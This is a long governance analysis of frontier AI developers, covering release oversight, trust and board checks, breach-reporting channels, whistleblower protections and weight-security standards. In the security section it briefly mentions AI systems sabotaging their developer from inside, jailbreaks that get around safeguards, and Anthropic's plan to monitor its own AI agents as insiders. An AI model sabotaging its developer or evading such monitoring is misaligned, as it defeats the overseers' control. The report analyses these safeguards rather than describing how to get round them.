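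At OpenAI, too, the chief executive decided to delay a release. In July 2025 Altman postponed the company's first open-weight model in years (one whose weights anyone can download) to allow more safety tests. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed tests on copies that staff had deliberately trained for misuse and concluded that the model did not reach the "high" threshold. OpenAI released it in August.

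The Safety and Security Committee's record is harder to judge because its proceedings are confidential. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. If it never has, the committee may be making managers fix problems before they ask for approval, or it may be approving everything. Outsiders cannot tell which without some account of what the committee has asked for.

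### Can an officer check the chief executive?

The obvious objection to these arrangements is that an officer who works for the chief executive is badly placed to refuse him. In Anthropic's own account of ordinary corporate governance, the board chooses the leadership team, which hires and manages the employees. Its policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" but has no rule on who designates the officer or whether Anthropic can remove one who refuses to approve a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the same problem and even less formal power.

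One reply is that the officer does not need to be independent if the rules are firm enough for him to point to. This worked better under Anthropic's earlier policy. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not release a model that had crossed a capability threshold without the required safeguards, so an officer could refuse on the basis of a written rule. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has asked whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, so the officer has to persuade his boss. Calvin criticised, among other things, the loss of the earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be a good reason, but the change still weakens the officer's position.

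Amodei and the officer still need the board's approval to change the policy, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the date it takes effect. The legal duty to consider the public benefit is much vaguer than these rules. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts said the company's governance structure gives it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

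Anthropic's responsible officer has access to the board, but the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires him to report on less than it once did. Version 1.0 required a general report every quarter, while under version 3.4 the quarterly updates cover only reports of possible breaches. The directors also see the internal comments on every Risk Report, and at least one of them must be able to receive complaints about the officer. The policy does not give the officer a separate right to take a disagreement with Amodei, his boss, to the directors, though he could still do so if he were willing to bypass Amodei.

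The Trust is the most substantial check on Amodei at Anthropic, since the trustees owe him neither their posts nor any of their wealth. They cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can elect and remove the directors who form a majority of the board. To stop a release against his wishes, they would have to persuade those directors to intervene, or replace them. That is a real threat over months, but it is much less useful in the week before a launch, particularly if the trustees first hear of the decision after Amodei has made it.

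Critics have long doubted that the Trust would survive a serious dispute with stockholders. Anthropic designed it with "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers described this as protection for stockholders against the trustees. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

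A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, concluded that Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers while the Class T shares existed, and that only the Trust could decide to convert them. Its author found this reading surprising. loops read the 2026 charter in much the same way, and inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Both sides could therefore be right if the charter protects the Trust but a separate document allows stockholders to end it.

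The stock market listing changed who holds this power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, states that the Trust still elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders jointly receive 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to NPR, dissolving the Trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

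This protects the Trust better against outside investors, who can no longer abolish it without the founders' agreement, and any one co-founder can save it by refusing. It is less reassuring as a check on the chief executive, because he and his closest colleagues are the ones who would have to agree to abolish it. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees. By NPR's figures, employees hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's equity, so they too would have a financial reason not to want a delay.

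Amodei said at the Nasdaq opening that Anthropic "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident in their safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). If he means it, the officer and the Trust will have little to overrule, so they matter most if he changes his mind or someone less cautious succeeds him.

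## Reporting violations inside the company and protecting employees who speak out

If a chief executive and a responsible officer both want to do something their framework forbids, the directors may not find out unless an employee tells them. Developers offer employees two kinds of help. A noncompliance channel lets them report internally that the company may have broken its own framework. Protection for speaking out is a promise not to punish or silence people who raise a safety concern, perhaps with a regulator or in public, whether or not the company has broken a rule.

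An employee can need a way to report violations internally without needing protection for speaking out, or the reverse, though people often treat both as "whistleblowing". If a researcher at Anthropic learns that the company has released a much more capable model without the risk analysis it promised to publish, that may be a breach of the RSP, and she can report it through the internal channel. If Anthropic has followed the RSP exactly but she thinks it is too weak, she has no breach to report, and she needs to know what will happen to her job and her shares if she says so publicly.

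Rewriting a framework can also reduce what employees can report as a violation without weakening the company's promise not to silence critics. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP replaced required safeguards with a weighing of risks against benefits. Anthropic kept its reporting channel, and the rewrite did not weaken its promise not to silence critics. But staff now have fewer firm rules to hold the company to, so an employee who thinks Anthropic has underestimated a model's risks will more often have a disagreement with the company's judgment than a breach to report.

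### Anthropic's channel, step by step

Anthropic makes the basic promise in the RSP and sets out the procedure in a separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. Much of what follows about the procedure comes from two outside nonprofits. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises people who work at AI companies, reviewed the first public version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, assessed the current version for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

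1. Any member of staff may report. AIWI found that Anthropic had written the first public version for employees and board members, but that research partners and outside testers also seemed able to use it.
2. The report must concern a possible breach of the RSP. A different whistleblowing policy, which Anthropic has not published, covers violations of the law and of other company rules.
3. The reporter may give a name or stay anonymous. Anthropic uses NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool, and investigators can put questions to an anonymous reporter without learning who it is.
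4. The reporter can choose who receives the report. The options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to him.
5. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report proves correct, and to document both the report and its findings.
6. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If Anthropic finds that a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.
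7. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

The sixth step is the strongest part of the arrangement, because managers cannot keep a complaint from the directors by deciding that it has no merit. But a report that arrives just after a quarterly update could take three months to reach the board, unless Anthropic has already confirmed both the breach and the danger. Those findings are the most likely to be disputed, and the people investigating them work for the company.

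The officer's role is also awkward because he is responsible for carrying out the RSP, so most reports of a breach are partly complaints about his own work, even if they don't mention him. He also interprets the policy, so he could answer a report of a skipped analysis by ruling that none was due because the new model was not "significantly" more capable. The employee has no formal right of appeal. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero out of ten each for appeals, confirming receipt within seven days, and telling the reporter the outcome within three months.

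### What changed between December 2025 and March 2026

Anthropic's staff had an anonymous reporting channel by May 2024, but the company did not publish the rules until December 2025. In the version dated 4 December, reports went to the officer, Jared Kaplan, and reports about his behaviour went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She sits on the board, so this arguably satisfied the RSP's promise to send such reports there. But she is also an executive, a co-founder alongside Kaplan, and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She would not have been an obviously neutral judge of an employee's objection to a decision the two men had made together.

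Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 to match version 3.0 of the RSP, and posted the new text on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels, in line with the RSP's new requirement that staff have a choice of recipients, and a way to ask informally about possible violations without filing a report.

Informal inquiries suit a policy that relies so heavily on judgment, because someone who isn't sure whether a rule applies can ask without accusing anybody. But Anthropic promises the board updates on *reports*, so if an executive settles a concern in an informal conversation, the directors may never hear about it.

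Anthropic kept the noncompliance clause word for word from version 3.0 to version 3.4, but it changed the rule on what staff may read. Under version 3.0, every employee with regular clearance would receive the unredacted Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, a group of at least 200 employees receives them, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. This affects the reporting channel because people can report only what they can see. Anthropic expects readers of the unredacted reports to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much.

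Version 3.4 still has no separate channel for complaints about the chief executive. The board-member rule applies to reports about the officer and doesn't require the board member to come from outside management. This is probably why the institute gave Anthropic zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, though the score seems harsh given that the company sends every report to its board within a quarter.

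### OpenAI's two routes

Under the noncompliance clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation through the company's general Raising Concerns Policy; there is no separate channel for breaches of the framework. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. The current version of the policy, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), has two reporting routes, and how a report is treated depends heavily on which one the employee uses.

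The first route is for misconduct, which includes fraud, harassment and "intentional violations" of OpenAI's policies on AI safety. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns it to an investigation team. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether somebody broke a law or a policy. The investigator then takes the findings to a manager to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI normally updates the person who made the report within 30 days.

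OpenAI has a separate process for AI safety concerns, which it says is not a formal investigation. Its first example of such a concern is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. Staff should usually raise these concerns in ordinary discussion with colleagues, but they can take them at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that Compliance runs. Compliance consults experts and decides what to do. It may conclude that the right people have already considered the question, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

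So an employee who says that a team *deliberately* skipped a required test can expect an investigation, while one who says only that the team skipped it may get a review of whether skipping it was a sound decision. This difference is hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework's promise to investigate. It also disadvantages the employee, who may know that the test didn't happen but not why.

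OpenAI justifies the split by saying that safety questions need a lot of context and that reasonable people disagree about them. That fairly describes many safety disputes, but whether a team ran a required test is a much simpler question, and Compliance could investigate it like any other alleged breach of the rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where a report of a framework breach goes | The officer, or an executive who does not report to him | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line |
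| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Formal investigation | Yes | If someone broke the rules intentionally |
| Deadlines | None | For misconduct, two business days to acknowledge and 30 days for an update |
| What reaches the board | Every report, in a quarterly update | Whatever Compliance decides to pass on |
| Check for retaliation afterwards | None | OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after some investigations |

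OpenAI gives better protection to employees who report violations, while Anthropic is better at making sure that its directors find out about them. When senior management supports a violation, informing the directors matters more than protecting the reporter.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large American developers publish much less. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct covers DeepMind's staff, lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and contract workers.

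Meta has an internal Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which it summarises in its code of conduct. In the institute's survey, Meta said it was also developing a channel for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and catastrophic dangers. Staff could report confidentially or anonymously, and every report would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer is in charge of building the models, so he would be among those receiving complaints about his own division's work.

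xAI has no public policy, but it has stated that its employees have protections for reporting "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. A skipped test would seldom count as an imminent threat, so the statement would be little use to someone reporting an ordinary breach of xAI's framework.

### Speaking outside the company

A scandal at OpenAI did much to bring about today's protections for employees who speak out. In May 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from revealing the agreements' existence. According to AIWI, OpenAI then dropped such clauses from future contracts and released former employees from the old ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Anthropic also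 removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

In June a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They wanted companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks. According to *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*, a post on a whistleblowing blog, they also asked companies to:

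- let current and former employees take concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to other suitable bodies;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public.

A month later, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the whistleblowers alleged the agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower payments. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have announced any action that followed.

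OpenAI had introduced the Integrity Line in April 2024, before the scandal broke. In October OpenAI (2024) published its Raising Concerns Policy, becoming the first frontier developer to publish such a policy. The same month, Anthropic added its limit on non-disparagement agreements to the RSP, where it remains in version 3.4. The limit covers job candidates as well as current and former employees. If Anthropic offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the signer must remain free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

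The last part addresses the secrecy of OpenAI's old agreements, but the protection covers only safety. Anthropic could still ask a departing employee not to criticise its pay or products, and the two sides could disagree about whether a particular criticism concerned safety, such as the view that the company is too commercial to be careful.

Criticism is also less useful when the critic cannot give evidence. Even without a non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality clause can stop employees from sharing information. OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A former researcher can therefore say that she thinks a model is dangerous but may not be able to publish the test results that convinced her, and the company can reply that she has offered no proof.

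Under the Raising Concerns Policy, staff may report to any government authority without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. But OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. Only its appendix for the European Union describes protection for public disclosure, because EU law requires it in certain cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. The companies have therefore done much more to meet the letter's demand for internal channels than its demand to protect people who go public.

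### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI and the Future of Life Institute have both tried to judge the policies, by quite different methods.

AIWI's public ratings measure how open companies are about their policies. *AI Companies*, its appeal to developers to publish those policies, distinguishes three levels. At level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At level 1, it publishes the whole policy. At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, how many reporters stayed anonymous, and how many later complained of retaliation. By December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had published their policies. The other four companies AIWI tracks (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) had not, and no company had reached level 2.

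AIWI has also assessed the content of OpenAI's policy against Transparency International's principles and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It sent its criticisms of the 2024 text to OpenAI, which said it was already working on a revision. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new text fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The policy had grown from 3 pages to 13, and AIWI called it the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. It still found no appeal process, no clear guarantee that Compliance was independent of executives, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

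For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 questions in five groups, using evidence from before 3 June. It drew the questions mainly from international standards and added some on AI, such as whether a company protects people who report breaches of its safety framework. The table gives the average for each group.

| Group of questions | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
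|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them (8) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations (5) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

The three leaders are too close to rank with confidence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall scores are averages of the five group scores, so the four questions about AI safety carry as much weight as the eight about channels. This favours Anthropic, which wrote its policy around the RSP. At least one mark also looks wrong. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, though OpenAI says in its policy that it can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. Full marks on that question would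 raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6.

Google's score is harder to interpret because Google keeps DeepMind's policy private. Google still scores about as well as the two companies with public policies. The institute gives zero where it has no information, but it counts a company's survey answers as information. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The two assessments may have covered different rules, but the gap between them is a good reason not to put much weight on survey answers.

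The other four companies in the index scored between 0 and 0.5. Three are Chinese, and the fourth, the French company Mistral, says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

None of these scores measures how a company actually treats people who complain. The institute considers that separately, and its panel of seven experts factors it into an overall governance grade. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The institute found Meta's scores for its written policy reasonable, but objected that the company was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and stifling dissent in other ways.

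### What an employee can rely on

An employee dismissed for using a company's reporting channel may have no right to sue, even though the dismissal breaks the company's promise. AIWI explains that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if the company makes that explicit and doesn't disclaim it in the employment contract. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss staff for almost any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's policy that goes beyond existing legal protections. Anthropic describes reporting a breach of the RSP internally as a protected activity, but AIWI was unsure what law, if any, that rested on.

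The employee would therefore have to rely on a statute, and some statutes protect only people who report outside the company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, don't protect someone who has not reported to the SEC. An employee who follows the company's advice to raise a problem internally first can therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator. The new state laws on frontier AI protect some employees who report serious dangers, but a federal bill to cover AI workers generally had not passed when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in January 2026.

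AIWI cites two figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme to show the danger of reporting internally. About three-quarters of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their company, and 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. But since most people start internally, they would face most of the retaliation even if internal reporting were no riskier. The figures also cover different groups of cases, so they can't be used to calculate how much riskier it is.

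The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, particularly if the company's lawyers handle the reports. The advice seems sensible for someone with evidence of fraud, since an agency can act on it. It is less helpful to a researcher who thinks a safety test was too easy. Breaking a voluntary framework isn't in itself illegal, so an agency may be unable to do anything, while her colleagues could run a better test the following week.

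When employees report a violation internally, the company controls who else finds out. Under the RSP, Anthropic may announce a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it has no duty to tell the public or a regulator. OpenAI's policy doesn't require it to pass confirmed concerns to a regulator either. For the government to learn of a problem, an employee will usually have to report it herself, with whatever legal protection she has.

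The other obstacle is that staff may not use the channels at all. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers subtler treatment, such as isolating someone, but it excludes honest feedback and performance management, so an employee could find it hard to prove that a bad review was retaliation. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are probably more worried than average, and AIWI does not say how many took part, so this is evidence that distrust exists but does not show how common it is.

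Usage figures would help settle the question, but every company in the index scored zero for measuring how well its system works. AIWI notes that Anthropic once informally shared some information on usage during a review of its RSP by the evaluation group METR. In the December 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, but did not say what it would measure or publish. By contrast, 54 per cent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

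Outsiders would need to interpret the number of reports carefully, since a company with none may have no breaches or may have staff who are afraid to report them. In a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, a higher volume of reports was associated with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. A handful of reports a year at Anthropic might therefore be a good sign. Anthropic already has to update its board on reports every quarter, so it could publish an annual total with little extra work.

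## Security programs

A company that promises to protect employees who report problems also has to guard against the few who might steal from it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all call for stronger security once a model becomes dangerous enough, because anyone who copies its weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. Security combines model-level and company-level requirements more clearly than any other duty in the frameworks, as the ASL-3 clause showed.

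### How the ASL-3 standard works

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model triggered the ASL-3 Security Standard if it reached either the weapons threshold or AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research. Only the weapons threshold also triggered the Deployment Standard, which covers misuse by users.

The security requirement also applied earlier in a model's life than the Deployment Standard. Once a model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic could not train another model of equal or greater capability until that security was in place, even if it did not plan to release the new one. It could continue training without meeting the Deployment Standard, because customers cannot misuse an unreleased model, though a thief can still copy it.

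The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most of Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten private groups with state-level resources. Anthropic left these out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That is plausible for weapons, since a state with its own weapons programme gains little from a model that mostly helps beginners.

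To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to identify the threats it faced, align its controls with established security frameworks, plan audits, and document how outside companies hosting its models would meet the same criteria.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3, on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but had not concluded that it had. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided to prepare the safeguards in advance after its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed some improvement on weapons-related tests. It put more than 100 new security controls in place. By then 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside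 the 5 to 10 per cent it had predicted.

Anthropic reserved the right to turn the measures off if it later decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It could easily turn off the filters that screen the model's answers. It seems much less likely to dismiss its new security staff or lift its limits on what software employees can install, particularly when its next model would probably need the same protection.

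### Which controls could stop at one model

Anthropic considered several routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights. Most start with an employee's device, a supplier, an office or a cloud service, so protecting only the model's own files would leave those routes open. The table lists the main controls from Anthropic's 2024 plans and its 2025 report and shows whether the company could limit each one to a single dangerous model.

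| Control | Could it cover one model only? |
|---|---|
| A second person's approval before anyone gets access to weights | Yes, since each model's weights can have their own rule |
| Limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights | Yes, if the model has a computing environment to itself |
| Security requirements for outside companies that host a model | Mostly, since they can apply to particular deployments |
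| Access by role | Partly, since permissions can be specific to a model but clearance levels apply to all staff |
| Physical sweeps | Only if one building is reserved for the model |
| Insider threat programme | No, since the same people work on several models |
| Approved software only on employees' devices | No, since one laptop serves for everything |
| Executive Risk Council | No, since it oversees the security programme as a whole |

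Restricting access to a model by role involves the whole company. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described several clearance levels, a data classification scheme, and detailed permissions for each role. It could limit one permission to a single model's weights, but to decide who should have that permission, it would first need to classify its data and sort its employees by role and clearance level, including those who never asked for access.

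The insider threat programme would teach employees about such threats and encourage them to report any. Physical sweeps would take place regularly and in response to particular events or threats, and Anthropic would hire or assign people to test whether they could get into its offices. The Executive Risk Council would review whether the programme met the company's contracts, its internal policies and the law. Anthropic's certifications, such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, also concern how the company is run.

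Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed security measures that covered only one model. If Anthropic could not meet the full standard in time, it could use an interim measure, such as keeping the model's weights in an isolated network built only for that purpose. The network would have to meet ASL-3, but the rest of the company would not have to change. This would suit a model that a few people were studying, but hardly one that the whole company used daily and sold to millions of customers.

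### RAND's five levels

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own term, which makes it hard to compare with other companies' promises. The most widely used common scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at each level should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
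|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber institutions, mostly state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

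Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard, meant to stop "most opportunistic attackers", roughly matches RAND's level 2, and ASL-3 is closest to level 3. Anthropic never defined its ASL-4 security standard in detail, but it was meant to protect against theft by states, and GovAI treats it as equivalent to level 4. These matches are based on which attackers each standard names, so they don't show that anyone has tested Anthropic's defences against those attackers.

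### Three companies' promises on one scale

The next table lists the three developers' promises and their triggers. Google DeepMind's are from its February 2025 framework and OpenAI's are from its April 2025 framework.

| Developer | Trigger | Security called for | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Weapons help for people with basic training, or automation of entry-level research | ASL-3 | 3, with less protection against insiders |
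| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | RAND level 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration of AI research | RAND level 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of any AI research team at Google, at similar cost | RAND level 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "high" standard | Not stated |
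| OpenAI | "Critical" capability in the same areas | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate controls | Not stated |

Google DeepMind calls for less security than Anthropic at the weapons threshold, but the difference is weak evidence of how well either company is protected. Google had been defending itself against state hackers for years before it wrote a framework, and the level in the framework is only a minimum. Google DeepMind also presented its levels as recommendations to the whole industry, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. Anthropic did something similar a year later.

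OpenAI describes its "high" standard through general principles, such as restricting access, securing the supply chain and commissioning audits. An outsider would find it difficult to say what level of attacker the standard is supposed to stop. The "critical" clause is firmer, since it halts development altogether, but OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026. (The EU Code of Practice and the new state laws have security clauses of their own.)

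### The insider amendment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Its only substantive change was to a footnote about employees. The ASL-3 Security Standard had previously required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, regardless of skill, and anyone Anthropic classed as a sophisticated insider.

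An employee counts as a "sophisticated" insider if she has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them, whatever her level of skill. Anthropic still had to protect the weights against employees with neither kind of access.

In its update log, Anthropic called this a minor revision. The changelog gives a separate reason for each threshold:

- **Weapons.** The danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.
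- **Automated research.** The danger mostly comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, for which nobody needs to steal the weights.

When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicly argued that the company had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute in order to meet it. He also doubted that the change was small, because outsiders did not know how many employees could get access to systems that process weights.

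Anthropic's argument about weapons gives too much weight to the number of employees who could steal a model. One successful thief could publish the weights, and anybody could then use the model without safeguards. A jailbreak may still be more likely than theft, but a company can usually patch a jailbreak and cannot recall a published model.

If the argument about research is correct and theft has little to do with the danger at that threshold, it is unclear why Anthropic required a standard against theft there.

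The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence of motive. Anthropic would naturally have reread the standard closely just before certifying that it had met it, and could equally have found a requirement that it thought had never made sense or one that it was about to miss. Either way, Anthropic decided what the standard should require shortly before judging its own compliance.

The amendment probably changed Anthropic's security practices less than it changed what the company had to prove. Under the controls Anthropic announced that month, employees needed a second person's approval to access weights, and the permission expired automatically. Both measures make theft harder for the insiders Anthropic had just excluded, but the company no longer had to show that these measures were enough.

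### Version 3.0: a recommendation and a roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) split the company's security promises into two columns, one for its own plans and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do.

In the company column, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as the standing minimum described earlier, including the narrower treatment of insiders from May 2025.

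Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds: when a model can help well-resourced teams create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and when it can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. At the research threshold, the recommendation also covers malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own standard nine months earlier. The recommendation is consistent with that exclusion because it applies to far more capable models, but it suggests that Anthropic expects its present protection against insiders to become inadequate.

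Version 2.2 had committed Anthropic to at least ASL-4 security at its highest research threshold. GovAI concludes that the rewrite weakened the company's future security commitments without lowering any existing protection. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, emphasised how much effort ASL-3 had taken and said RAND's level 5 was not currently possible.

It is hard to measure what Anthropic lost by dropping the old commitment, partly because a footnote in version 2.2 already let it lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Version 3.0 in effect reverses the default, so Anthropic now starts from weaker security and adopts stronger measures if other developers do, or if it has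 a clear lead.

Other companies' security can therefore trigger two of Anthropic's duties, and an inspector checking either one would first have to look at those companies. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match their protection and to delay development until it does. If a single competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

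### What a standing program gains and loses

Anthropic (2026) now sets out its plan for stronger security in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, updated on 19 October. Its broadest security goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027. By January 2027, it also aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic counts its own AI systems as insiders, a sensible precaution after the 2026 incidents involving agents being tested.

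A standing security program has some advantages over requirements triggered by capability thresholds. Security takes a long time to build, so a company that waits for a dangerous model before starting will be late. Anthropic had its ASL-3 controls ready for Opus 4 because it started early. GovAI, drawing on Anthropic's own account, describes a second advantage. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached one. It has less reason to play down a model's abilities if the security work is due anyway.

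The programme can also change as the company learns. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of its most ambitious security research by four and a half months to put more people on the broad list of improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of what its main work would look like under extreme security, and said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Under a fixed standard written in 2024, Anthropic might have spent those months meeting a requirement that no longer seemed the best use of its staff.

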